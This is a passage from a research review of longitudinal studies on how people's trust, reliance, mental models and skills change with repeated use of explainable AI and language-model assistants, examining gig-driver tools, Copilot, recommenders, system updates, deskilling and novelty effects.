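People's reasons for trusting a system can change even if their level of trust does not. Bernardo and Seva (2023), in *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, looked for such a change over three days. Participants identified species in 25 photographs a day with help from an AI that always explained its answers. For each photograph, they rated the explanation's usefulness, their emotions and their trust, and the researchers recorded whether they relied on the AI. Of the 123 participants, 103 provided usable data, and most of the others had dropped out.

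Bernardo and Seva used a statistical model to estimate how strongly trust depended on perceived usefulness and on emotions. The coefficient for usefulness fell from 2.43 on the first day to 0.68 on the third, while the coefficient for emotions hardly changed, from 1.66 to 1.81. In interviews, participants said they had at first studied the explanations to learn the AI's limits, but by the third day treated them more as a quick cue.

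A smaller coefficient means that the difference in trust between people who found the explanations useful and people who did not had narrowed, which doesn't mean that trust fell. Everyone saw explanations, so the study can't show whether participants had become used to the explanations or simply to the AI. The third-day ratings were also running averages that included the first two days, which makes it harder to see how opinions had changed by then.

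Bernardo and Seva recommend that designers of systems meant for longer use focus on the emotional effect of explanations. This could be risky, because a reassuring explanation might raise trust in wrong answers as much as in correct ones. Their results do not separate trust in correct answers from trust in wrong ones.

An experiment with X-ToM, a system that explains how it recognises people's body parts in photographs, offers weaker evidence of change across sessions. Eight people used the system repeatedly and were tested after each session. Their scores improved significantly only after two or three sessions for one of the system's three recognition methods, and after four or five for the other two. The researchers called these scores "reliance", but the tests measured how accurately people could predict what the system would recognise, which is closer to testing a mental model. The study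 had only eight participants and no comparison group, and the improvement could have come from practice with the test.

### Drivers deciding when to work

Researchers set the tasks in the studies so far. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) instead studied people making decisions that affected their own income. They built a scheduling tool for gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber and DoorDash and choose their own hours. Drivers entered their available hours and either the most they wanted to work or the least they wanted to earn. The tool estimated the earnings for each hour and recommended a schedule. For example, a driver with ten free hours who wanted to work only six would see the six with the highest expected earnings.

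The estimates were averages of what drivers in the same city had earned at that time of the week, so the tool was much simpler than most current AI systems. The researchers also chose not to emphasise to drivers that it used AI. They compared four ways of presenting the estimates:

- **Weekly estimate:** the average expected earnings for each hour and for the whole week.
- **Daily estimates:** the same hourly figures, but with a total for each day instead of the week.
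- **Ranges:** a low, average and high estimate for each hour and for the week. The low and high figures came from the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings.
- **Ranges with cautious wording:** the same ranges, with text saying what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn.

In September 2023, 51 drivers in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston saw their first schedule from the tool and rated their trust in it. They could then use the tool on seven days within two weeks. On each day, they received a schedule by email half an hour before their available hours began, and they were free to ignore it. Later that day, they answered a short questionnaire about their trust, their earnings and whether they would rely on the tool the next day. Drivers could earn $40, including a $20 bonus for finishing the study, but only 33 of the 51 finished.

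| Presentation | Trust before use (1–5) | Trust during use (1–5) | Reliance (0–1) | Trust after use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly estimate | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 3.59 |
| Daily estimates | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 | 3.27 |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 | 3.52 |
| Ranges with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 | 3.21 |

The last three columns are estimates from statistical models. They apply to drivers who felt they had earned less than the tool predicted, so they are more useful for comparing presentations than for judging overall levels.

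Before use, ranges produced significantly more trust than a single weekly estimate (4.18 compared with 3.34, p = 0.028). A single-session study would have ended there, and its results would have favored ranges. After a week of use, trust was about the same for both (3.52 compared with 3.59, p = 0.86). This later comparison has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from ranges.

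The first and last columns also come from different questionnaires. The researchers left questions about distrust until the end because asking them earlier might have made drivers warier. The drop from 4.18 to 3.52 in the ranges group therefore doesn't mean those drivers lost two thirds of a point of trust. Readers can compare only the gap between presentations, although 18 of the people who gave the first rating had left before the last one.

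The differences may also be due to chance. Comparing the four presentations with one another on four measures gives 24 comparisons, six per measure. Five had p-values below 0.05, where about one would be expected by chance if the presentations made no difference. But the smallest p-value was 0.018, and none would remain significant under a standard correction for six comparisons, which requires a value below about 0.008.

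### How the drivers' earnings affected trust

Drivers said their earnings roughly matched the tool's estimate on 49 percent of the days they reported, exceeded it on 23 percent and fell short on 28 percent. On the first day, trust was about 0.4 points higher among drivers who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted. According to the researchers' model, this gap closed by the fourth or fifth day because trust rose faster on disappointing days than on successful ones.

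This surprising result has at least two plausible explanations. Drivers may have learned that one bad day is weak evidence about a tool whose predictions are averages. Or the drivers most annoyed by a bad day may have left, so the disappointing days later in the study came mainly from people who still liked the tool.

Perceived accuracy also affected reliance. Among drivers with equal trust, the model's estimate of reliance was 0.63 for those who thought the tool's prediction had held up and 0.41 for those who did not. After accounting for perceived accuracy, trust was not significantly related to reliance. A driver might keep using the tool after a good day without thinking much of it in general, so measuring only trust would have been a poor way to predict what these drivers did.

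The seven drivers interviewed reacted differently. One became keener to follow the schedule after his earnings rose by 20 to 30 percent. Another lost trust partly because the low end of the range seemed implausible to him, even though his version used the cautious wording. Three said their first day or two affected how willing they were to follow the recommendations for the rest of the study.

### Lower trust with higher reliance

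Drivers who saw daily estimates or cautiously worded ranges reported the least trust during use, yet they relied on the tool significantly more than drivers who saw weekly estimates. Chen and colleagues suggest that these presentations may have given drivers realistic expectations, which kept them interested despite their lower trust.

Dropout is another possible explanation because of how the researchers measured reliance. They recorded a 1 if a driver planned to use the tool at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's questionnaire, and a 0 if the driver planned to use it less, paused, or did not complete the questionnaire. A driver who left the study therefore counted as not relying on the tool but was left out of later trust averages.

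Suppose two groups of ten drivers each use a different presentation. In each group, five drivers rate their trust at 4 and five rate it at 2. Nobody's rating changes, and everyone who stays keeps using the tool. Four of the sceptical drivers using presentation A leave, while everyone using presentation B stays.

| | Presentation A | Presentation B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting drivers who stay | 5 | 5 |
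| Sceptical drivers who stay | 1 | 5 |
| Average trust among those who stay | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Share of starters who count as relying | 60% | 100% |

Presentation B appears to produce less trust and more reliance, although opinions of the tool are identical in both groups. The real study had the same pattern of dropout, with far fewer drivers dropping out of the groups with daily estimates or cautious wording.

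Chen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that the groups already differed on the first day, when dropout was still fairly even. Trust that day was 3.67 with the weekly estimate and 3.87 with ranges, compared with 3.06 with daily estimates and 3.22 with cautious wording. Dropout therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference in trust. It could still explain much of the difference in reliance, since leaving the study lowers that score by definition.

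If the presentations themselves persuaded sceptical drivers to stay, that would be a benefit, but a different one from persuading them to follow the schedule. Researchers could distinguish the two by recording which recommended hours drivers worked and by paying them to keep answering questions after they stop using the tool.

Showing uncertainty is also only one kind of explanation. A range shows a driver how much their earnings might vary, but it doesn't explain why Friday evening should pay better than Tuesday morning. The results may not apply to explanations that give reasons, such as heatmaps or written arguments. Even so, this is one of the few studies to compare ways of explaining an AI recommendation while people used it repeatedly in their own work.

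### Language-model assistants

Recent studies have followed people using language-model assistants for days or weeks, but they mostly tested things other than explanations. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students before and after an 80-minute class on GitHub Copilot, which writes and explains code, and again after a ten-day project. About half had never used Copilot. For the project, the students added a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

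Students' trust in Copilot rose on average both after the class and after the project. By the end, however, they overwhelmingly emphasised that a competent programmer needed to check or correct its work.

Students said they trusted Copilot more after seeing it produce correct code, learning how it used the surrounding program, and learning some basics of how language models work. Incorrect suggestions were a main reason for trusting it less. The class included a ten-minute introduction to language models and a demonstration by the instructor, which may have made the early ratings unusually favourable. Every student received both, so the study can't show how much the general explanation of language models contributed to their trust.

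*Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, also found a positive trend. People found the chatbot increasingly competent and useful over successive sessions, whether or not it was personalised. They also felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. Such feelings could make someone more willing to accept an answer without checking it, but the experiment didn't establish which of these changes caused the others.

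Trust in particular answers can fall even while people's general impression improves. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to study eight people's ordinary conversations with language models for two weeks. The extension prompted participants for a rating after a conversation about a practical matter, such as travel or shopping. If it later detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation, it prompted them to say whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

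Participants rated 71 of the 182 conversations a second time. Trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), and most changes were downward. Participants said they changed their minds after checking other sources or looking at their options again, not simply because time had passed. With only eight participants, one or two unusually critical people could have produced much of this result. The extension collected second ratings only when it detected a later event, so ignored advice was probably less likely to get one.

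Another risk is that people rely on AI more without getting better at checking it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times about solving problems with AI and concluded that their trust had moved towards reliance rather than balanced collaboration. It based this conclusion on the relationship between AI use and measures of confidence, which is weaker evidence than a record of how often people accepted wrong answers.

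Surveys taken at a single time can't show how trust develops. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of 115 people at university, more frequent users of ChatGPT trusted it more, while people who felt they had a better understanding of language models trusted them less. Frequent use may build trust, but people who already trust ChatGPT are also likely to use it more often. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), another study based on a single survey, calls for longitudinal research into how repeated use and software updates affect trust.

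### Reasoning and sources

None of these longer studies randomly varied whether people saw an assistant's reasoning or sources. The evidence on those features comes from short experiments, whose results suggest several ways longer use could matter.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people were worse at detecting incorrect answers when they saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it. Familiar problem-solving language led them to infer that the answer must be right. Explanations that gave points both for and against the answer helped people judge it better. With repeated use, people might learn that fluent reasoning can lead to a wrong answer, but only if they find out about enough of the errors.

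Showing sources had a different effect in *PaperTrail* (2026), which tested an interface that linked each claim in an answer about academic research to its evidence. Participants trusted the language model less with this interface, but their reliance on the model didn't change significantly. One suggested reason is that they had to learn an unfamiliar interface while completing a writing task in limited time. After a month of use, people might find it easier to act on their doubts, or they might stop looking at the evidence.

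People may also fail to lower their trust after seeing bad sources. In a single session, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) gave some participants randomly chosen citations that did not match the chatbot's answers. Those who checked one did not report significantly less trust on the next three questions than on the previous three. A user who noticed many such citations over several weeks might react more strongly, but this experiment can't show whether that happens.

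Trends within a session don't reliably predict trust in later weeks. *Authorship Drift* (2026) measured trust after each exchange while people wrote with a language model. Trust rose by an average of 0.11 points per exchange on a seven-point scale, mainly among people who had started with low trust, while their confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount. At that rate, someone who began at 4 would reach the top of the scale after about 27 exchanges, which a regular user could complete in a few days. The rise must therefore slow or reverse at some point, and a single writing session is too short to show when.

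## Do users come to understand the system, and what happens to their own skill?

People can come to trust a system more, or less, without learning anything about how it works. Regular use ought to teach them something, since they can compare each output with what they expected. Two studies that followed people for days or weeks suggest that use can correct wrong beliefs about details but rarely changes people's basic idea of how the system works.

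### Six weeks with a display on the manager's door

In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) studied a system that estimated whether a manager could be interrupted. For six weeks, screens outside four managers' offices in a university's human resources department showed the estimate as a colour between red (busy) and green (available). A statistical model produced the estimate from sound in the office, keyboard and mouse activity, the windows open on the manager's computer and nearby wireless access points. The researchers had trained a model for each manager over three months and didn't change it during the study.

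The study focused on eight employees who reported to these managers and knew nothing about programming or machine learning. Four saw only the colour, and the other four also saw an explanation listing up to three inputs that mattered most at that moment, such as talking in the office. The researchers interviewed everyone once before installing the screens and about once a week afterwards. Each time, they asked which inputs the system used, how important each one was and how the system combined them.

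As the weeks passed, the employees named fewer inputs, and a larger share of those they named were correct. This improvement came from discarding wrong guesses, since the average number of correct inputs they named was 2.1 in the first week and 2.0 in the last. They sometimes discarded correct inputs too. One person ruled out sound because the colour had not changed after a conversation in the manager's office.

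Their ideas about how the system combined its inputs hardly changed.

| Belief about how the system worked | People |
|---|---|
| It checks a fixed list of yes-or-no rules | 2 |
| It recognises the manager's current activity and looks up its priority | 2 |
| It compares current activity with past levels | 3 |
| The manager sets the colour by hand | 1 |

The third belief was closest to the truth, and two of the three people who held it had seen no explanations. The person who believed the manager set the display manually had seen explanations, but thought they were meant to justify the manager's choice. When the display showed red although the manager was free, this person assumed the manager had forgotten to change it.

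Explanations made no measurable difference to either kind of belief. With four people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large benefit. The interviews suggest why any benefit may have been small. Employees who learned from the display that the system used a particular input had nearly always forgotten it a week later, except when the input was sound. The explanations also listed inputs without showing how the model used them, so they gave people little reason to revise their basic idea. The employees also may not have looked at the screens very often. They and two colleagues filled in 43 short questionnaires at the doors, 29 of them in the first two weeks, and reported relying on the display in only nine of the 43.

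### Five days with a music recommender

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested whether instruction at the start would work better. They gave 62 people access to AuPair, an internet radio service that chose songs and let listeners correct its choices, for example by asking for more energetic songs or telling it to avoid a genre. All participants had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls, and 30 of them had another 15 minutes on how AuPair worked, including how it judged that two artists were similar. Everyone could then use it as they liked for five days, and the researchers asked them to listen for at least two hours.

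On the first and last days, participants answered six multiple-choice questions about how to get a certain result from AuPair. Each answer counted as +1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by the participant's confidence from 1 to 4, so total scores could range from −24 to +24. Someone with four right answers at confidence 3 and two wrong ones at confidence 2 would score 12 − 4 = 8.

People who had received the longer tutorial scored significantly higher on both days, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. The extra 15 minutes of teaching therefore improved understanding more than five days of use did. The knowledge also lasted, at least for those five days, although AuPair never explained its choices during use.

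By the end of the study, the less informed group was about as confident as the better informed one that it had described AuPair's reasoning correctly. Participants with the short tutorial rated their confidence at an average of 4.5 out of 7 on the first day and 5.25 on the last, while the other group went from 5.6 to 5.3. A researcher who measured understanding only by self-report would have concluded that using the system had closed the gap in understanding.

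Individual participants improved, and those who improved most were more likely to say that correcting AuPair had been worth the effort. But improvement accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in these answers, and the longer tutorial did not make people significantly more satisfied with the music.

People can learn more about some other systems by using them. Kulesza and colleagues mention research in which repeated use of gesture-recognition software taught people the most important features of how it worked. The feedback each system gives may explain the difference. Someone who waves at a camera sees at once whether the software recognised the gesture, and can try again with a slower wave. A listener who hears a disappointing song can't easily tell whether the recommender misinterpreted an instruction or its library had nothing better.

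### Why a first idea can persist

The employee who thought the manager controlled the display could fit any observation into that belief. Tullio and colleagues compare this with "cognitive lockup", Neville Moray's term for what happens when experienced operators explain a fault within their existing mental model instead of questioning the model. They doubt the term fits people with only five weeks' experience, several of whom had little confidence in their explanations. People can evidently keep a mental model they are unsure of, perhaps because they have no better one.

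First impressions affect mental models as well as trust. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), students used an AI system to search 30 cooking videos and check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The system recognised some foods and actions well and others badly. Half the students started with rules that showed its strengths, and the other half with rules that exposed its weaknesses. Some students in each half also saw explanations, which marked the relevant parts of a video and listed what the system had detected there. The analysis covered 110 students.

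Students who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first, apparently because they accepted too many of its answers. But they had a more accurate picture of its strengths than the other group, who underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at.

Explanations did not remove these effects or help students predict the system's output for new images. Students were right about 60 percent of the time with or without explanations, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. But those who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions.

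The task took only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show how long a first impression lasts. But students who saw the weaknesses first said they used the explanations less. This suggests that a poor first impression could persist in longer use, because people might ignore the information that could correct it.

### Why people overrate their understanding

Psychologists had found the same kind of overconfidence long before explainable AI. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called it the "illusion of explanatory depth". People think they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works, but they rate their knowledge lower after being asked to explain it.

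In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for this illusion in people reading AI explanations. They ran one study with 40 participants under observation and another with 107 crowd workers. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests in a table, each with an AI prediction of the risk that the borrower would fall behind on payments. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell after the researchers tested it.

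Chromik and colleagues give two reasons why such explanations encourage the illusion. First, people turn a few individual cases into a general rule, and notice that the rule doesn't fit other cases only when they have to state it. Second, people mistake knowing which facts a model uses for knowing how it uses them. Suppose a missed payment greatly raises the predicted risk for self-employed applicants but barely matters for employees. A lender who has seen the shading for three self-employed applicants may feel sure how missed payments affect risk, and be wrong about the next employee.

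People seldom have to explain a system to anyone in ordinary work, so the illusion of understanding could last for months. It could also do damage if, for example, employees overrule a good model because they think they understand it. Stating their beliefs may not be enough to remove the illusion. AuPair's listeners described how they thought it made decisions before rating their confidence. Nobody told them which of their answers were wrong, and the less informed group still became more confident.

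### When an update makes a correct mental model obsolete

Even an accurate mental model describes only one version of a system. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied updates that make a system more accurate overall but introduce mistakes in cases the old version got right. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

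Suppose an AI system reads 100 invoices, 80 typed and 20 handwritten. The old version reads every typed invoice correctly and misreads every handwritten one. A clerk has learned this, so she accepts its results for the typed invoices and reads the handwritten ones herself, getting 18 of the 20 right. The table shows what happens if she keeps this habit after each of two possible updates.

| Version | Typed correct (of 80) | Handwritten correct (of 20) | AI alone | Compatibility | Clerk and AI together |
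|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 0 | 80% | | 98% |
| Update A | 80 | 10 | 90% | 100% | 98% |
| Update B | 70 | 20 | 90% | 88% | 88% |

Both updates make the AI equally accurate, but update B lowers the joint result by 10 percentage points because the clerk accepts ten new errors. She would do slightly better by accepting everything, but she can't know that until she discovers the change. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) reports that Bansal and colleagues found this kind of loss in their experiments, where people's decisions became significantly worse when an update broke their expectations of where the AI would be right and wrong.

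Explanations could warn the clerk if they showed that the new version was misreading a typed figure. But an update can also change the explanations, even when the recommendation stays the same. Wang and Yin studied such changes in three online experiments with 361, 394 and 412 participants. In the first, participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. In the other two, participants could use common sense to predict whether borrowers would fail to repay loans.

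Each participant made 15 decisions with the AI's help, learned that the AI had been updated, and made 15 more. Each explanation named the two facts that contributed most to the prediction. Within each experiment, everyone received the same recommendations throughout. After the update, the explanations stayed the same for some people and changed partly or almost completely for others. This design separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of any change in the advice.

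Changing the explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the AI in any of the experiments, but it did affect opinions about the loan system. Satisfaction rose by about 0.4 standard deviations when the new explanations replaced irrelevant facts, such as the month of the loan, with sensible ones, such as income, and fell by about the same amount when irrelevant facts replaced sensible ones. Trust ratings moved in the same directions, but less clearly.

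People who noticed a bigger change in the explanations also tended to think the AI had become more accurate, though the size of the change was unrelated to the AI's accuracy. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements, so they take a visible change as a sign of progress. That assumption would encourage the clerk to check less after update B, even though the update called for more checking.

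These experiments provide little evidence about users with well-established habits. The median session lasted about 12 minutes, and people had only 15 cases to form a mental model before the update. Those cases repeated three simple patterns, yet only 330 of the 1,167 participants, or 28 percent, correctly answered three questions about them. Someone who had used the loan system for a year might notice a change faster, or might have stopped reading the explanations. Because the recommendations did not differ between groups, the experiments also can't show whether explanations would help people detect new errors after an update.

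### Learning from advice

Understanding an AI system is different from being good at the task. A radiologist can know exactly where a system fails and still become worse at reading scans unaided. Explanations might prevent this decline by teaching people the task itself, as a senior colleague's reasons can teach a junior one.

Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested this idea in three experiments, reported in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). Participants made nutrition decisions with help from a simulated AI, and the researchers checked whether they had learned anything they could use without it.

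| What people received | Better decisions with help? | Learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before deciding | Yes | No |
| Recommendation and explanation after making a first choice | Yes | No |
| Explanation only, with no recommendation | Yes | Yes |

In all three cases, people had information they could have learned from. Gajos and Mamykina think people learned from it only in the third because they had to work out the answer from the explanation. If a recommendation is already on the screen, someone can make a good decision without thinking about the reasons.

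This result is promising for explanations but less so for most existing systems, which show the recommendation first. It also came from short sessions on a task in which people could act on the explanation alone. A doctor might not be able to reach a diagnosis from a list of influential inputs.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, found that programmers learned less when they could use a current type of AI assistant. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know, and let half of them use the assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. People who had asked the assistant to explain things or answer conceptual questions tended to score higher than those who had mostly let it write the code. But they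 chose to ask, and may have been more interested in learning, so the experiment doesn't show that giving explanations to the others would have helped them.

Choice also matters in a much larger study of chess players by Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert. The 2024 version used records of about 52,000 players on an online platform where they can ask a chess program to analyse their finished games. Players asked for feedback more often after successes than after failures. Feedback on failures was associated with better play later, and feedback on successes with worse play. Stronger players asked about their failures more often and gained more, so the feedback widened the gap between strong and weak players. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) draws a similar main lesson from the 2026 version, that players improved or stagnated depending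 on how they chose to engage with the feedback.

Chess players get feedback after a decision and must make the next move alone, whereas a doctor or loan officer who sees advice during every decision may get far less unaided practice. The study also didn't compare feedback with and without explanations, so it can't show whether they would help weaker players learn from their mistakes.

### Losing a skill at work

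Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

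The fall suggests a loss of skill, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout the same months. Changes in workload or in the patients examined without AI could explain some of the fall. The software showed doctors where to look, and the study didn't compare it with a version that gave reasons, so it didn't test explanations. Of these four studies of skill, only the nutrition experiments varied whether and how people received explanations, and they didn't follow participants over weeks.

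### What remains unmeasured

de Jong argues that even studies of repeated use mostly ask whether people rely on AI appropriately, and not whether they can still reason without it. Good results with AI can hide a large loss of skill. Suppose a doctor makes 400 yes-or-no decisions with a system that is right in 380 of them. If she follows all the correct advice and catches 12 of the 20 errors, she is right 98 percent of the time. If her own judgement deteriorates and she catches only 6, she is still right 96.5 percent of the time. Her results on cases without advice might have fallen much further, but a log of assisted decisions would not contain any.

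The doctor may not notice the loss. De Jong cites an experiment by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which language models improved people's performance but left them overconfident about their accuracy.

One proposed remedy is to make people think before they accept advice, for instance by asking them for their own answer first or asking them questions about the case. This has reduced overreliance in single sessions, though mainly among people who enjoy demanding thought. De Jong points out that people may learn to reflect only when the software prompts them. If their employer then replaced the tool, they would lose both the advice and the habit of checking. A fair test of lasting skill would therefore have to remove the prompts as well as the advice.

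The right amount of help may also change as a person learns. A beginner might benefit from having to answer before seeing the advice, while an expert might find the same step tedious and ignore it. Software could adapt to each user's ability, but it would first have to assess that ability, and de Jong warns that this would take away some of users' control over their own professional development. Employers may also be reluctant to make users answer first, because they often buy AI to save time, and a tool without that step will look faster from the first day.

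## Do explanations lose their effect once they are familiar?

Suppose a pharmacist uses an AI system that flags risky prescriptions, and she can click on each flag to see the reason for it. She opens 80 percent of the reasons in her first week, but only 20 percent by the third month. This decline could have at least four causes, so her employer can't conclude from it alone that the explanations have stopped working.

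A user may open a system's explanations less often over time for several reasons. She may have opened them at first out of curiosity that has since worn off, which is known as the novelty effect. She may have learned to use them well, so that she opens them only in doubtful cases and knows which line to read. She may have grown tired of them and stopped reading explanations that would still help her. Or she may no longer need to read them because she has learned their content, for example that the system objects to a certain pair of drugs because of the risk to the kidneys.

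### Telling the causes apart

The table shows how each cause might affect a group of pharmacists. In this example, pharmacists get 70 percent of difficult cases right if they have only ever seen the flags, and 78 percent when they first see the reasons as well.

| What happened by the third month | Reasons opened | Correct with reasons available | Correct just after losing them |
|---|---|---|---|
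| Curiosity wore off | 20% | 72% | 70% |
| They learned to use the reasons | 20% | 82% | 70% |
| They tired of the reasons | 20% | 72% | 70% |
| They learned the content | 20% | 78% | 78% |

The opening rate is the same in every row, so we can't use it to identify the cause. We learn more by removing the reasons. Pharmacists who had learned to use the reasons lose 12 points, while those who had learned their content lose nothing and still do better than colleagues who never had explanations. Those who had tired of the reasons lose only 2 points, although a newcomer would still gain 8 from reading them.

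Comparing pharmacists before and after a holiday might show whether they were tired or had lost curiosity, which can't be determined from accuracy alone. Tiredness should ease after a break, but curiosity about a familiar feature probably won't return. Researchers could also put something unusual in an explanation, such as a reason that plainly doesn't fit the patient, to check whether pharmacists still read it. Those who have learned to read quickly should notice it, but those who have stopped reading won't.

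Opening rates also depend on whether researchers calculate them per patient or per appearance. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a redesigned alert that appeared 4.92 times per patient, up from 1.12 before the redesign. Clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so clicks per appearance fell from about 0.6 to 0.14.

### Ten sessions with a writing tool

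*Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) tested whether people find a generative AI tool less useful once they know it well. Twelve computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, each used the tool ten times over three weeks. It helped them write the opening of a social media thread that introduces a technical topic to the public. GPT-4 supplied ideas and drafts in seven steps, and users could see and edit the instructions the tool sent to the model.

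In interviews after the seventh and tenth sessions, the researchers asked participants when they had come to understand the tool fully. Eleven of the twelve named a session between the third and the sixth, 4.27 on average. The twelfth never reached that point. Ratings of the tool's usefulness averaged 5.47 out of 7 before participants felt familiar with it and 6.32 afterwards.

The increase came from features that people had to learn. Ratings for editing the instructions rose from 5.07 to 5.87, and ratings for notes and bookmarks rose from 3.44 to 4.30, while ratings for the seven steps hardly changed. Participants also felt less time pressure, and one said she chose among the suggestions faster because she already knew what each step meant. If the researchers had measured only how long people spent on each step, they might have mistaken this skill for a loss of interest.

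The before-and-after averages may hide a small novelty effect. Usefulness scored 5.82 in the first session, above the average for the whole early phase, so enthusiasm may have dipped before it rose. The twelfth participant, whose topics didn't suit the tool, also complicates the comparison, because Long and colleagues counted all ten of this person's sessions as "before familiarisation". If this participant's ratings averaged 4 and every session counted equally, the other eleven people would have averaged about 5.8 in the early phase, and their ratings would have risen by about 0.5 points instead of 0.85.

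The study shows that interest in an AI tool does not always fade within ten uses, but it did not test explanations. A writing tool produces new text for every topic, while explanations of routine decisions may repeat the same few reasons, so people have more cause to stop reading them.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

A much larger experiment did find that an initial advantage faded. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in the user. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation on scales from 0 to 100. About 89 percent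 completed the study.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. A single-session study would have measured the initial advantage correctly, but it would not have shown that most of that advantage disappeared within a month. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train AI models on such short-term preferences.

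The advantage of the warm versions shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, the fall was about 3.2 points and the rise about 3.6, so more than half of the lost advantage came from higher ratings of the cold versions. In a study of explanations, the gap between users with and without them could likewise narrow because those without them work out the system for themselves.

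The topic of conversation had a similar effect. Half of the participants discussed emotional matters and the others British politics. Emotional conversations were 2.6 points more engaging at first, but this advantage fell by about 0.22 points per session, so it would have disappeared after about 12 sessions. Averaged over the month, the difference was not significant.

These results concern a chatbot's manner, whose effect may wear off differently from that of information. People did not find the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones, either at first or later, so the results don't show whether a real advantage in helpfulness, which explanations are supposed to provide, would last. Helpfulness ratings can change with use, since those for emotional conversations fell relative to those for political ones.

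The sadness people reported when conversations with the chatbot ended grew by about 1.9 points per week on average, and faster with the warm versions, so lower ratings didn't mean they had lost interest in it. Similarly, users who rate explanations as less interesting after a month might still object if their employer removed the explanations. Satisfaction ratings alone would therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether to keep an explanation feature.

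### Little attention from the start

People who pay little attention to explanations after months of use may have paid little attention from the start. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that people often gave explanations little time even in a single online session. The analysis covered 283 people, who each judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Most also saw which facts had influenced the AI, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text.

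In 44.8 percent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. Spillner and colleagues had also hidden an instruction in one explanation that asked people to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those shown it did not follow it. This figure probably exaggerates their inattention, because the researchers concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well, and because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice.

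People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who took more than 20 seconds. This may be because the slower decisions involved harder cases.

Participants spent 54 percent as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This difference can make attention seem to fade in a longer study. Suppose a user spends 10 seconds on an explanation when the AI disagrees with her and 5.4 seconds when it agrees. In the first month they disagree in 40 percent of cases, so her average is 7.2 seconds. She learns from the system, and by the sixth month they disagree in 10 percent of cases. Her average is now 5.9 seconds, a fall of 19 percent, although she still spends the same time on each kind of case.

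Longer viewing doesn't prove that an explanation is helping, either. Texts held people's attention longest in this experiment, but participants with no experience of AI who read them switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73 percent) as when it was right (77 percent). In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. The explanations didn't significantly change how often participants accepted the AI's advice or how confident they were. The researchers suggest that people treated the explanation as reassurance and checked less themselves. If attention to such an explanation faded, users might look at the plan more carefully.

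### Alerts that doctors stop answering

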